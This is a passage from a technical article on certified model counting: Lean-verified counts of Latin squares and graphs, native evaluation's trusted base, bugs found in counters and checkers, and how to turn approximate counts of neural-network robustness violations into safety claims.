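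For order 7, there are 309 possible second rows but only four combinations of cycle lengths, so four certified counts are enough. One is for the row 2143675, which swaps two pairs of symbols and cycles the other three. This row appears second in 55,296 reduced squares. There are 35 rows of this type, so they account for 1,935,360 reduced squares. The other three types add 15,006,720, for a total of 16,942,080. Multiplying by $7! \times 6!$ gives 61,479,419,904,000 Latin squares.

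Lean proves every step of this calculation, including that the list of types is complete. A script wrote the list, but a missing type would make the proof fail.

Order 8 has seven types, and their certificates would still have been too large, so Fichte and Szeider split each type again by fixing three cells of the third row. This led to 737 certified counts.

| | Order 7 | Order 8 |
|---|---|---|
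| Certified counts | 4 | 737 |
| Total size of certificates | 0.70 GB | 7.9 TB |
| D4 | 4 seconds | 10 hours |
| Generating certificates | 27 seconds | 135 hours |
| Lean | 64 seconds | 90 hours |
| Peak memory in Lean | 3.9 GB | 21.6 GB |

The times are sums over all certificates, so the elapsed time is shorter if several machines share the work. For order 8, producing and checking the evidence took about 22 times as long as compiling the circuits with D4.

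The largest certificate was 32.7 GB. Lean can process files of this size because it uses lrat-catcher, which reads the refutation in blocks. In Szeider's own tests, lrat-catcher checked a certificate of about 500 GB with less than 4 GB of memory.

### Using a count in another proof

Once a count is a theorem, it can help to prove theorems that aren't about counts. One example concerns graphs on 13 vertices in which no three vertices are all connected to each other and no five are all unconnected. Fichte and Szeider combined 113 certified counts to prove that exactly one such graph exists, up to renaming the vertices. They then checked that a particular graph has this property, so every graph with the property is a renamed copy of it.

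To count graphs up to renaming, they used Burnside's lemma, which is already in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The lemma states that the number of different graphs equals the average number of graphs that a renaming leaves unchanged. For triangle-free graphs on three vertices, doing nothing leaves all 7 unchanged, each of the three swaps leaves 3 unchanged, and each of the two rotations leaves 1 unchanged. The average is $(7 + 3 \times 3 + 2 \times 1)/6 = 3$, and the three graphs are those with no edges, one edge and two edges. For ten vertices, 42 certified counts give 12,172 triangle-free graphs up to renaming.

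### The competition formulas

Fichte and Szeider also ran count-catcher on the 180 competition formulas from the CPOG tests. D4 could compile 123 of them, and the generator wrote certificates for 97 of those within 4,000 seconds. Lean turned 96 of the certificates into theorems and ran out of time on the other, which was 126.9 GB. Giving the generator 10,000 seconds produced 8 more theorems, bringing the total to 104. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues had verified 111 in their CPOG tests, but with the fast unverified checker.

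These 104 theorems are weaker than those about Latin squares. The formulas exist only as files, so each theorem is about the output of a parser written in Lean when it is applied to a file's text. There are also no encoding lemmas, because nobody has defined in Lean what the formulas represent.

The three checks took about a quarter of the time of CPOG's verified checker. The complete Lean run also loads Mathlib, which takes much longer than the checks when the certificate is small. The table shows the median ratio of count-catcher to CPOG's verified checker, so values below 1 favor count-catcher.

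| Certificate size | Certificates | Time for the three checks | Time for the whole Lean run | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 MB | 18 | 0.22 | 86 | 37 |
| 10 to 100 MB | 15 | 0.28 | 3.9 | 12 |
| 100 MB to 1 GB | 43 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 2.5 |
| Above 1 GB | 15 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.53 |

The comparison leaves out the 14 proved formulas with the slowest certificate generation, so it provides little evidence about the hardest cases. Including certificate generation, both approaches take about the same time in the median. A user willing to run the computation for a checked count can therefore get a theorem with about the same amount of computation.

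### The price of native evaluation

Lean normally relies on its kernel, a small program that checks every step of every proof. The kernel is too slow to run a certificate checker on gigabytes of data, so count-catcher uses native evaluation. Lean compiles the checker to machine code and runs it. If the checker returns "true", Lean adds that result as an axiom, which the kernel accepts without repeating the computation.

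Fichte and Szeider compared kernel checking with native evaluation on the 99-step refutation for a very small problem, the domino tilings of a 4 × 4 board. The kernel took 24 seconds and native evaluation took 16 milliseconds, which is 1,500 times faster. On a 6 × 6 board, the kernel ran out of memory at 64 GB.

The speed comes with a larger trusted base. The user has to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, including a library for large numbers and the fast replacements that Lean uses for some of its own functions. The compiled checker must also match the definitions in the proof, and Lean does not test this when it loads the checker. For a streamed refutation, the code that reads the file must deliver every block exactly once. CPOG's verified checker also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime.

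The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that native evaluation can lead to invalid proofs wherever the compiled code and the kernel would give different results. Independent proof checkers can't recheck these computations because they have no access to Lean's compiler. Mathlib doesn't accept proofs by native evaluation, so it can't include the count theorems in their current form.

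A user can easily see a theorem's dependence on native evaluation by asking Lean to list the axioms behind it. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that Lean would replace its general axiom for native evaluation with a separate, named axiom for each computation. For the Latin squares of order 7, the list contains Lean's three standard axioms and eight from native evaluation, two for each certified count. For order 8, it contains 1,474 from native evaluation.

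A proof also can't reveal that someone defined "model count" incorrectly. To look for such mistakes, Fichte and Szeider ran the checker on more than 12 million certificates for small formulas, most of them deliberately damaged. It accepted about 1.55 million, and listing the formula's models confirmed the count for each one.

### Listing every solution instead

McCreesh, Nordström and colleagues (2026) certify counts more simply in *Proof Logging for Projected Enumeration (and Counting?) Problems in VeriPB*. The solver logs every solution it finds, and the count is the number of logged solutions. For each one, the checker adds a constraint that excludes it. When the solver has found them all, it proves that the resulting constraints contradict each other.

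For $F$ with the projection set $\{a, b\}$, the log would contain three solutions. Excluding them adds the clauses $\neg a \lor \neg b$, $\neg a \lor b$ and $a \lor \neg b$. These clauses and $a \lor b$ from $F$ leave no possible values for $a$ and $b$, so the list is complete.

The difficulty was keeping the shortcuts that make solvers fast. For example, $F$ contains no negations, so a solver that only needs one solution can set all four variables to true. A counter that did this would miss solutions. McCreesh and colleagues proved that such shortcuts are safe as long as they don't change any variable in the projection set. Here, the solver may still set $c$ and $d$ to true, but not $a$ or $b$.

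CakePB, the verified checker for these logs, has a smaller trusted base than count-catcher, because its proof in HOL4 extends to the machine code. McCreesh and colleagues also proved the equivalent of an encoding lemma for one kind of problem, counting maximal cliques, which are groups of mutually connected vertices that no further vertex can join. A user can give the checker a graph and get a verified number of maximal cliques. The checker confirmed all but one of the results from an earlier set of clique experiments, and ran out of memory on the remaining one.

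The approach works only for small counts because the log grows with every solution. There are about $1.09 \times 10^{20}$ Latin squares of order 8, and a checker that read a billion per second would take more than 3,400 years. Symmetry considerably reduces the number of squares to list, though. The seven second rows that count-catcher needed for order 8 have only about 1.8 billion squares between them, if their counts are close to the average. For order 7, the four rows have about 220,000, which a solver could easily list.

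The case for circuits is stronger for other counts. One of Fichte and Szeider's theorems gives the number of ways to mark cells on a 10 × 10 board with opposite edges joined so that every cell has a marked neighbor. That number is about $1.68 \times 10^{28}$, but the certificate was only 0.24 GB and Lean needed 15 seconds.

VeriPB may eventually certify large counts too. McCreesh and colleagues added a way to prove that two sets of constraints have the same number of solutions. A solver could then rewrite a problem into one that is easy to count. Suppose each solution to the rewritten problem has one item from each of three groups, of sizes 10, 5 and 8, and one particular pair from the first two groups is forbidden. The count is $10 \times 5 \times 8 - 8 = 392$, which can be calculated without listing the solutions. There is not yet an agreed class of easily countable problems or a verified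 program that counts them.

### What a neural network would need

Fichte and Szeider report no encoding lemma for a neural network. All their encoding lemmas are about mathematical objects such as graphs, tilings and Latin squares. For the robustness questions about BNNs, the lemma would have to establish a one-to-one correspondence

$$\{\text{models of } F\} \;\longleftrightarrow\; \{\,x \in \{0,1\}^n : d(x, x_0) \le r \text{ and } f(x) \ne f(x_0)\,\}.$$

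Here $f$ is the network, $x_0$ is the reference input and $d$ is the number of bits in which two inputs differ.

For the three-input neuron from the introduction, the formula would consist of the neuron's six clauses, the clause $\neg x_4$ for a changed output, and the clause $x_1 \lor \neg x_2 \lor x_3$, which excludes the one input that differs from $(1, 0, 1)$ in all three bits. It would have three models, one for each input that changes the output at $r = 2$. The variable $x_4$ does not affect the count because the inputs determine its value.

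A real network is harder, partly because the definition of $f$ should start from the trained constants, such as the threshold 1.065, so that the proof also covers rounding it up to 2. If the definition already contained the rounded thresholds, the theorem could be true of the wrong network.

Helper variables are another problem because the sorting circuits in NPAQ's formulas leave some of them free, so one input can match several models. An encoder could add clauses that determine every helper, but this would make the formulas even larger. Another option is to count over the input bits only, but count-catcher does not support such projected counts yet. Fichte and Szeider note that supporting them would require a different check that the circuit implies the formula.

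Avoiding clauses altogether might also help, since *PBLean* (2026) brings pseudo-Boolean proofs into Lean and a neuron can be encoded as just two pseudo-Boolean inequalities. But the proof would still need a counter that can finish, and the exact counter GANAK finished fewer than half of the BNN questions even without producing evidence for its counts.

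## Errors that were found and what each tool still trusts

Developers of certified counting tools found nine errors, some in programs that other people were already using. Two were described earlier: the missing condition $\varepsilon \le 1$ in the published analysis of ApproxMC, and an overly permissive rule for sums in CPOG, which its developers tightened when they tried to prove it correct. The other seven were in the counter, its solver, the checkers and the proof about one checker.

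### Errors in the counter and its solver

Tan and colleagues found two previously unreported faults in ApproxMC. It drew its random bits with a slight bias, and it went into an infinite loop on certain random seeds. They probably found these faults when they had to rework this part of the program to take its random bits from outside.

The effect of biased random bits depends on the form of the bias. Suppose each bit were independently 1 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. If a solution sets every variable in $S$ to false, only the bit that chooses odd or even decides whether it satisfies a constraint, so its chance of satisfying the constraint would be off by 0.01. With one true variable, the error would be 0.0002, and each further true variable would make it 50 times smaller. A bias like this would hardly change a count. Dependent bits could do much more damage, for instance by making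 several rounds choose similar cells. In either case the theorem no longer applies, because it assumes perfectly fair and independent bits.

A run stuck in an infinite loop cannot return a wrong count, but it can still weaken the guarantee if the user restarts with a new seed. If the program hung on 10% of seeds, the bound on the share of wrong counts among runs that finish would rise from 20% to about 22%.

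CryptoMiniSat, the solver inside ApproxMC, had a bug in how it handled XORs. SAT solvers keep a watchlist for each literal, containing the clauses to check when that literal gets a value. To reduce the overhead of storing every XOR as clauses too, CryptoMiniSat's developers had detached these clauses, taking them off the watchlists but leaving them in memory. Tan and colleagues blame the resulting complexity for the bug, which they found while changing the solver to write proofs.

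The neural network version of the solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, had a bug in how it counted a neuron's true inputs. Take the small neuron $x_1 + \neg x_2 + x_3 \ge 2 \leftrightarrow x_4$ and suppose that $x_4$ is false. At most one of the three literals can then be true, so the solver flips them and works with

$$\neg x_1 + x_2 + \neg x_3 \ge 2.$$

Yang and colleagues found that the solver flipped the literals in the constraint but not in the watchlists. Suppose the solver now sets $x_1$ to false. This makes $\neg x_1$ true, so one more true literal is enough and nothing else follows yet. But with the old sign in the watchlist, the solver would record a false literal and require both remaining literals to be true, which forces $x_2$ to be true and $x_3$ to be false. Three settings of $x_2$ and $x_3$ are actually possible, so a counter that relied on this solver would miss two of them.

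The proof checker rejects such a step. To justify forcing $x_2$, the solver would have to derive the clause $x_1 \lor x_4 \lor x_2$ from the neuron. The checker would set all three variables to false, find only one true literal in the neuron, and reach no contradiction. Yang and colleagues found the actual bug by running benchmark questions through their certification tools, and report that conventional tests would have had difficulty detecting it.

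### Errors in checkers and their proofs

A checker can be wrong too, as the developers of CPOG showed for CD4, the compiler that annotates its own circuits. CD4 lists the clauses it learned during compilation, and a program called DRAT-trim has to confirm that they follow from the formula. But DRAT-trim is a checker for UNSAT proofs, so it also accepts clauses that exclude some, but not all, of the solutions. Bryant and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two formulas over three variables:

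$$\phi_1 = (x_1 \lor x_3), \qquad \phi_2 = (x_1 \lor x_3) \land (x_2 \lor \neg x_3).$$

$\phi_1$ has six models and $\phi_2$ has four. Any model of $\phi_1$ becomes a model of $\phi_2$ if we set $x_2$ to true, so DRAT-trim accepts the extra clause. A faulty version of CD4 could receive $\phi_1$, compile $\phi_2$ instead, list the extra clause among its learned clauses, and pass every check with a count of 4.

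Bryant and colleagues confirmed this with CD4's own compiler and checker. To close the gap, they added an option to DRAT-trim that accepts only clauses that follow by reverse unit propagation, since these never exclude a solution. The gap can cause harm only if CD4 compiles a formula incorrectly, but the check is meant to catch exactly such errors.

CPOG's own C checker, cpog-check, had an arithmetic bug. The program stores a large number in blocks of nine decimal digits and divides out factors of 2 and 5 to keep numbers short. It used only the last block to determine how many factors to remove. This is safe up to the ninth power, because the higher blocks are all multiples of $10^9 = 2^9 \times 5^9$, but it can give wrong results beyond that.

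For example, the last block of 1,000,001,024 is 1,024, or $2^{10}$. Dividing the full number by 1,024 gives 976,563.5. The program would discard the remainder and keep $976{,}563 \times 1{,}024 = 1{,}000{,}000{,}512$, which is 512 too small.

Fichte and Szeider found the fault when they ran both CPOG checkers and count-catcher on the same 91 certificates. cpog-check reported a wrong count on 7 of them. The smallest case was a graph problem with 8,281,581,627,129,350,099 solutions, for which it reported 8,281,581,627,129,036,755. The first 13 digits agree, so anyone who compared rounded values would have missed the difference. Fichte and Szeider changed one line so that cpog-check never removes more than nine factors at once. It then gave the correct count on every certificate they retested, including those 7.

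CPOG's verified Lean checker gave the right count every time, but its correctness proof had a gap. Fichte and Szeider compared the checker's trusted base with their own and found that the archived version depended on two unproved lemmas from an outside library. Bryant and colleagues had written that all their specifications were completely proven, apart from stated assumptions about Lean and the input files. Lean lets a developer leave a lemma unproved and continue, but it lists the omission among the axioms behind any theorem that uses the lemma. Fichte and Szeider closed the gap with direct proofs that avoid the two lemmas, which left the executable and its results unchanged.

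### What exposed the errors

| Layer | Error | What exposed it | Wrong counts reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Missing condition $\varepsilon \le 1$ | Proof in Isabelle | None |
| Counter | Biased random bits in ApproxMC | Building the certified version | None |
| Counter | Infinite loop in ApproxMC | Building the certified version | None |
| Solver | Detached XORs in CryptoMiniSat | Adding proof output | None |
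| Solver | Unflipped literals in CryptoMiniSat-BNN | Running the certification tools | None |
| Checker | CPOG's rule for sums | Proof in Lean | None |
| Checker | CD4's use of DRAT-trim | Analysis by a rival team | Only in a deliberate test |
| Checker | Arithmetic in cpog-check | Comparison with other tools | 7 of 91 |
| Proof of the checker | Two unproved lemmas in CPOG | Comparison of trusted bases | None |

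The developers credit the routine use of certificates, in which a solver produces a proof and a checker tests it, with finding the error in only one of the nine cases. People found most of the other errors because they had to write down exactly what a program did or what a theorem assumed. This benefit comes mainly from building a certified tool, so a user who only runs the finished checker gets less of it.

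Finished checkers still protect against solver errors that nobody has noticed, such as a missed solution in a cell, but not against biased random bits. The certified version avoids ApproxMC's faulty sampling only because its random bits come from a separate program, which has to be correct.

These cases can't be used to estimate how often counters are wrong, because the developers reported what they came across while building their tools, and nobody searched all the programs with equal care. Parts that no certified tool covers, such as ApproxMC's preprocessing, got less of this scrutiny. Most of the bugs are not known to have made any published count wrong. The CryptoMiniSat bug may have affected published ApproxMC results, or it may have occurred only in rare situations.

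CertCheck found no certificate errors on the general test set, but Tan and colleagues report this result for the latest versions of their tools, which already contained the repairs. Even if the 1,018 certificates it accepted were a random sample of those that people will want to check, zero failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. They are not a random sample, because they exclude the certificates that were too hard to check.

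### How much agreement between counters is worth

Running a second counter takes much less effort than building a certified one, and it revealed the fault in cpog-check. However, a disagreement between two counts shows only that at least one is wrong. In 1965 Church published a value for Dedekind's number $M(7)$, the number of monotone Boolean functions of seven variables, and in 1971 Lunnon published a different one. It took a third calculation, by Berman and Köhler, to confirm Church's value and show that Lunnon's was wrong.

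Agreement between counters is most useful when their methods have little in common. Fichte and Szeider proved four counts that, as far as they know, nobody had listed before. With no published values to compare against, they ran GANAK and SharpSAT-TD on the same formulas and got the same four integers. Those two counters have a common ancestor, so their agreement with D4 is stronger evidence than their agreement with each other. Because all three received the same formulas, their agreement cannot reveal an encoding error, but the encoding lemmas proved in Lean rule one out here.

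*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) provides a more independent comparison for binarized networks. It counts inputs exactly with binary decision diagrams (BDDs). For each neuron, the diagram reads the input literals in order and tracks how many are true. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs about 2,550 nodes. The tool then combines the neurons into one diagram per output class, which represents all the inputs in the chosen region that the network assigns to that class.

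Zhang and colleagues report that their tool was 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ, the approximate tool of Baluta and colleagues, and more accurate. Their tool handled networks with up to 200 hidden neurons and 784 inputs. Its better accuracy is expected because it produces exact counts rather than estimates, and doesn't mean that NPAQ's estimates fell outside their tolerance. The comparison is several years old and predates the counters that keep neurons whole.

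Agreement between the two methods is good evidence because they work so differently. BDD4BNN uses no random bits, XORs, SAT solver or clauses, so it lacks most of the steps where the errors above occurred. However, it converts neurons into "at least $k$" constraints in much the same way as NPAQ. If both tools rounded a threshold such as 1.065 in the wrong direction, they would agree on a count for the wrong network. Running the trained network on every input avoids this problem, and is feasible for small questions such as the 960 in the robustness tests.

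The counts from BDD4BNN's diagrams can also be checked without a second counter. Every input in the region belongs to exactly one class, so the class counts must add up to the size of the region, which is 5,051 for a 100-bit image with up to two changed bits. This check would detect a missing input but not one counted in the wrong class.

Comparing estimates is far less sensitive to errors than checking with CertCheck. If a faulty solver missed 40% of the solutions in every cell, the estimates would be around 0.6 times the true count, which is still within the usual tolerance, but CertCheck would reject the first incomplete list of solutions.

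For exact compilers, Bryant and colleagues describe a cheap comparison that is stronger than comparing counts. Two different circuits can have the same count by coincidence. For example, a circuit for $a$ and one for $b$ are each true in half of all assignments. The remedy is to give each variable a random weight from a finite number system and compute a weighted count for each circuit. Equivalent circuits always get the same value. If two circuits differ, then with $n$ variables and $m$ possible weights the probability that they get different values is at least

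$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right)^n.$$

With 1,000 variables and about $2^{61}$ possible weights, the chance of missing a difference is less than 1 in $10^{15}$. The test is almost as good as a proof that two compilers agree, but it doesn't show that either circuit matches the formula. Both compilers could have the same error or start from the same faulty preprocessor output.

### What fuzzing finds and misses

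Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and looking for crashes or wrong answers. CryptoMiniSat's developers already fuzzed the solver, but Tan and colleagues concluded that their standard fuzzing setup could not have found the bug with detached XORs. They have since added problems that produce XORs, and they now pass the solver's proofs to the checker. The proofs let the fuzzer test each reasoning step, so a faulty step causes a failure even if the final answer is right.

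Fichte and Szeider fuzzed count-catcher thoroughly, testing it on more than 12 million certificates, most of them damaged. The checker rejected about 5 million because a step of the refutation failed or the refutation never reached a contradiction, and about 2.5 million because the circuit did not imply a clause of the formula.

The mutations rarely tested some of the other conditions. Only two certificates failed first because a node referred to something that did not come before it. None failed because the circuit had no declared root, because the formula used a variable outside the declared range, or because the circuit and the theorem disagreed about the number of variables. The 12 million generated certificates therefore might not have exposed a checker that omitted one of these tests. To cover this gap, Fichte and Szeider also made 46 certificates by hand, including at least one faulty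 one for every condition, and the checker handled all 46 correctly.

Fuzzing is also limited because it requires a known correct count, and enumeration provides one only for small formulas. A formula with 20 variables has at most 1,048,576 models. The fault in cpog-check occurs only with numbers of more than nine digits, so testing millions of formulas this small would probably never have triggered it. Testing larger formulas would have required another counter for comparison.

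Yang and colleagues note that neural network verification tools have also repeatedly given wrong answers in the field's annual competitions. One adversarial input can refute a claim that a network is robust, or a reported count of zero. But if a tool reports 961 adversarial inputs and the true number is 518, no single input can reveal the error.

### What each tool still trusts

Even after these repairs, an accepted count depends on things the tools do not check. The table lists what a user has to trust besides the proof assistant's logic and the physical computer.

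| Tool | Random bits | Parsing and file code | Compiler and runtime | Hardware model | Definitions | Encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertCheck | An outside generator | Yes, including calls to the UNSAT checker | Isabelle's code export and a Standard ML compiler | CakeML's, for the UNSAT checker | Clauses and XORs, in both Isabelle and HOL4 | Yes |
| CertCheck-BNN | An outside generator | As for CertCheck | As for CertCheck | As for CertCheck | Also neurons, in both systems | Yes, but without translating neurons into clauses |
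| CPOG, Lean checker | None | Yes, but the user can compare files | Lean's | None | Formulas and counts, in Lean | Yes |
| CPOG, C checker | None | Yes | A C compiler and the whole program | None | No formal definitions | Yes |
| SCPOG | None | Only in the separate counting program | Only for the counting program | CakeML's | Formulas and circuits, in HOL4 | Yes |
| count-catcher | None | Only for formulas from files and streamed refutations | Lean's | None | Formulas, counts and objects, in Lean | No, if the user proves an encoding lemma |

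"None" under "Hardware model" means only that a tool has no proof at the machine-code level, so its users rely on the compiler instead.

A user can easily reduce how much they have to trust. CPOG's Lean checker has no proof for the code that reads its input, but it can print the formula and certificate it has read. Comparing the printout with the original files would reveal a clause the parser dropped. The user then has to trust only the printing code and the comparison program. For CertCheck, a similar printout of the formulas it sends to the UNSAT checker would help close the gap between the Isabelle and HOL4 proofs.

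Several of the past errors were in the kinds of components that current tools still trust. ApproxMC's random bits were biased, and CertCheck depends on an outside generator for its random bits. cpog-check made errors on large numbers, and both Lean-based tools use GMP, an unverified library, for large-number arithmetic. A similar fault is much less likely in GMP, which has had far more use and testing than the few routines in cpog-check. SCPOG's unverified step from circuit to count calls for more caution.

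The number of entries in a tool's row is a poor measure of risk. CertCheck has the most entries, but its random bit generator and file-passing code are small enough to review. cpog-check needs no random bits or proof assistant, but its user has to trust the entire program, including its checking logic.

A person also has to check the definitions. For count-catcher, the ones that matter are short, such as the few lines that define a Latin square. Fichte and Szeider disclose that they used AI assistance for the implementation and for drafting the paper. This is a reason to look more carefully at the definitions and at the native code that reads streamed refutations, because no proof can show that these are right. It is no reason to doubt the steps that Lean's kernel has checked, since the kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it.

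## What a safety argument needs from a count

In a safety argument, a count is evidence for a claim about a system, for instance that a network mislabels very few of the inputs near a given image. Deriving the claim from the count takes arithmetic and careful reasoning about probability. The claim also depends on facts that no counting tool checks.

### From a count to a claim

Consider an invented case. A BNN has 100 input bits, and a safety team wants to know how many inputs within Hamming distance 3 of a reference input get the wrong label. The number of inputs within that distance is

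$$1 + 100 + 4{,}950 + 161{,}700 = 166{,}751.$$

The team runs the certified counter with $\varepsilon = 0.8$ and $\delta = 0.2$, and CertCheck-BNN accepts a count of 1,984. This is $2^5 \times 62$, so the median round stopped after adding five XOR constraints, with 62 solutions in its cell.

If the count is within tolerance, the true number of violations $N$ satisfies

$$\frac{1{,}984}{1.8} \le N \le 1.8 \times 1{,}984,$$

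which puts it between 1,103 and 3,571. Dividing by 166,751 gives a share between about 0.66% and 2.14%. A safety argument usually needs only the upper end. The theorem bounds the chance of either error together, so the team still has to allow the whole of $\delta$ for the upper end alone.

The team also has to count violations rather than safe inputs, because the tolerance is multiplicative and so is narrow in absolute terms only when the count is small. If the team had counted safe inputs and got 163,840 ($2^{12} \times 40$), the true number could be as low as 91,023, and up to 45% of the inputs could violate the property.

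The numbers here are small so that they are easy to follow. An engineer could run this network on all 166,751 inputs in about a second and get the exact answer. The same reasoning applies when there are $2^{96}$ inputs and nobody can try them all.

### Twenty questions and one failure probability

A procedure that may miss the tolerance in one run out of five is weak support for a safety claim, and the support weakens as the argument relies on more counts. If the argument covers twenty reference images with $\delta = 0.2$ for each, up to four of the twenty counts could be outside the tolerance on average. Even if the runs use independent random bits, the chance that all twenty counts are within tolerance is only guaranteed to be at least $0.8^{20}$, or about 1.2%.

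By the union bound, the probability that at least one count misses is at most the sum of the individual failure probabilities. To keep that probability within 0.05 for twenty questions, the team can set $\delta = 0.0025$ for each. The bound holds even if the misses are correlated, so all twenty questions could share one set of random bits, provided the team fixed all the formulas before drawing the bits. Independent bits would allow a only slightly larger $\delta$ of 0.00256.

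A smaller $\delta$ takes more rounds. The numbers below come from the same binomial calculation that gave nine rounds for $\delta = 0.2$, with a failure bound of 0.36 per round.

| $\delta$ | Rounds, each with its own UNSAT proof | Most solutions a certificate can list |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9 | 1,378 |
| 0.0025 | 97 | 14,138 |
| 0.001 | 117 | 17,038 |

The twenty questions would need up to 1,940 UNSAT proofs instead of 180. In the BNN tests, a certified count with nine rounds took about 345 seconds on average. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, 97 rounds would take about an hour, and all twenty questions would take less than a day on one machine. Harder questions could still run out of time or memory, but for an average question the extra computation is a poor reason to leave $\delta$ at 0.2.

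Unlike the failure probability, the tolerance does not grow when the team adds counts together. If every count is within a factor of 1.8 of its true value, so is their sum, and the team can report a total for all twenty images with the same $\varepsilon$.

### Wrong counts among the accepted ones

The theorem that Tan and colleagues proved about CertCheck bounds the probability that a count is both accepted and wrong. Someone who holds an accepted count would rather know how likely it is that an accepted count is wrong. Let $a$ be the share of seeds for which CertCheck accepts the counter's certificate. Then

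$$\Pr[\text{wrong} \mid \text{accepted}] = \frac{\Pr[\text{accepted and wrong}]}{a} \le \frac{\delta}{a}.$$

If CertCheck accepts on every seed, the two probabilities have the same bound. With $\delta = 0.2$, the bound rises to 0.4 at $a = 0.5$ and to 1 at $a = 0.2$, where the theorem would allow every accepted count to be wrong.

The worst case occurs only if CertCheck is more likely to accept a wrong count than a right one. A time limit could cause this, because a round that gives too low an estimate tends to stop after fewer XOR constraints, which may make its UNSAT proof easier to find. If so, runs with low counts would finish more often than runs with high ones, and undercounting violations is the dangerous kind of error. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, 184 of 1,202 checks ran out of time or memory, but these checks were on different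 formulas, so they don't show what share of seeds fails for any one formula.

The difference matters most when a run fails and the team tries again. Suppose it draws a new seed after every timeout, stops at the first accepted count, and allows at most $k$ attempts. The probability that it ends up with a wrong count is then at most

$$\delta \cdot \frac{1 - (1-a)^k}{a} \le k\delta.$$

With $\delta = 0.2$, $a = 0.5$ and three attempts, this is 0.35.

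The team can avoid the problem by keeping the seed and giving the checker more time or memory. For a given formula and seed, CertCheck can accept only one count, so repeating the check does not select among counts. If the team wants to allow new seeds, it should fix the number of attempts in advance and divide $\delta$ by it. With three attempts and a total $\delta$ of 0.0025, each attempt gets about 0.0008 and needs 121 rounds instead of 97.

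Deliberately choosing among seeds is worse, because someone who runs ten seeds with $\delta = 0.2$ can submit the lowest count with a genuine certificate. The chance that at least one of the ten counts is outside the tolerance can be as high as 89%, and the lowest count is the one most likely to be too low. A smaller $\delta$ makes this harder. Finding a seed that gives a wrong count takes at least five tries on average at $\delta = 0.2$ and at least 400 at $\delta = 0.0025$, though 400 tries are still feasible on a computer cluster.

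To prevent anyone from picking a favorable seed or adapting the formula to the seed, the team first publishes a cryptographic hash of the formula, which commits it to that formula. It then takes its random bits from a public source that releases them later. A public random value is usually a few hundred bits long, but 97 rounds over 100 variables need 969,903 bits, so the team would have to stretch the value with a pseudorandom generator. The theorem assumes truly random bits, so using a generator adds an assumption, though a mild one for a good cryptographic generator.

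If the team finds a mistake in its encoding after a run, it should also draw new random bits for the corrected formula. The result from the old bits may have influenced the correction, for example because the team looked for mistakes only when a count seemed too high. Follow-up questions that the team thinks of after seeing a count need new bits for the same reason.

### What to report with the number

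A reader can only evaluate the count of 1,984 if the argument also gives:

- the formula or its hash, and the projection set
- the tolerance, preferably as a range for the true count
- the failure probability, and the total over all counts in the argument
- where the random bits came from, and whether the formula was final before anyone saw them
- how many runs the team started, including those that ended without an accepted count
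- the checker and its version, so that the reader can look up its trusted base

With $\delta = 0.0025$ and the same count, the team in the invented case could write:

> Of the 166,751 inputs within distance 3 of this image, at most 3,571 (2.14%) violate the property, according to the formula with the hash given below. This is one of twenty bounds, and the method has at most a 5% chance of getting one or more of them wrong. The team fixed all formulas before it received the random bits and started one run for each formula.

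The clause "according to the formula" is necessary because the certificate covers the formula and not the network.

### Questions that need less

Many safety questions don't need an approximate count. If the requirement is that no input in a region violates the property, a single UNSAT proof is enough. The proof uses no randomness, so there is no $\delta$ to report or seed to choose.

Small counts are also exact, because ApproxMC lists all solutions if there are fewer than the threshold. The team can raise the threshold by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it is 4,548, and the first run suggested at most 3,571 violations. A second run would probably list every violation, and one UNSAT proof would show that the list is complete. The count would then be exact, with no failure probability. It would take one UNSAT proof instead of 97, although that proof has to cover the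 whole region and may be harder to find than a proof about a single cell. If the first estimate was wrong and there are more than 4,547 violations, ApproxMC continues with its usual rounds.

For larger counts, an exact certificate such as CPOG's removes the failure probability $\delta$ when the compiler can finish, but exact counters failed on more than half of the BNN questions.

Random testing is the simplest option when violations are common. The team draws inputs at random from the region, runs the network on them and counts the wrong labels. If it sees no violation in $n$ tests, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the share of violations is below $p$, as long as

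$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05.$$

If violations do occur, standard Chernoff bounds give the number of tests needed to estimate their share within a factor of 1.8.

| Share of violations | Tests without a violation, for 95% confidence that the share is lower | Tests to estimate the share within a factor of 1.8, with failure probability 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 5,100 |
| $2^{-40}$, or one in 1.1 trillion | about 3.3 trillion | about 56 trillion |

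In the invented case, if the share is at least 0.66%, testing fewer than 8,000 random inputs would give an estimate with the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as 97 certified rounds. The tests need no formula, solver or proof assistant. They can run on the deployed program, so a mistake in the encoding cannot affect the result.

Testing becomes impractical as violations get rarer. For a share of $2^{-40}$, the 3.3 trillion tests take 38 days at a million inputs per second, which is feasible for a tiny network. For a share of $2^{-60}$, the same test would take more than 100,000 years. ApproxMC needs no more rounds for rare violations than for common ones. If all 100 input bits are free and the share is $2^{-40}$, there are $2^{60}$ violating inputs, and each round adds about 54 XOR constraints to reach a small cell. However, the resulting formulas may be hard to solve.

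### From the trained network to the formula

However small $\delta$ is, the team needs evidence that the formula's solutions are exactly the inputs the trained network mislabels.

The certificate can help test this. Each round's cell is a random selection of the formula's solutions, and the certificate lists every solution in the cell. The team can run the network on all the listed inputs in seconds and check that each label is wrong. If a tenth of the formula's solutions were not real violations, a cell of 62 would contain about six such solutions on average, so nine rounds would almost certainly reveal the mistake.

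The opposite mistake is to leave a violation out of the formula, so that it can't appear on any list of the formula's solutions. To look for omissions, the team can run the network on random inputs and check that every violation it finds also satisfies the formula. If 1% of inputs are violations, 10,000 random inputs produce about 100 to check. If violations are too rare to find this way, the team needs a proof that the formula includes them all.

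One possible proof uses two encoders written independently by different programmers. The team combines the two formulas over the same input bits and uses a SAT solver to search for an input on which their outputs differ. An UNSAT proof then shows that the two encodings agree on every input. Both could still be wrong in the same way, for example if both programmers misread how the network stores its constants.

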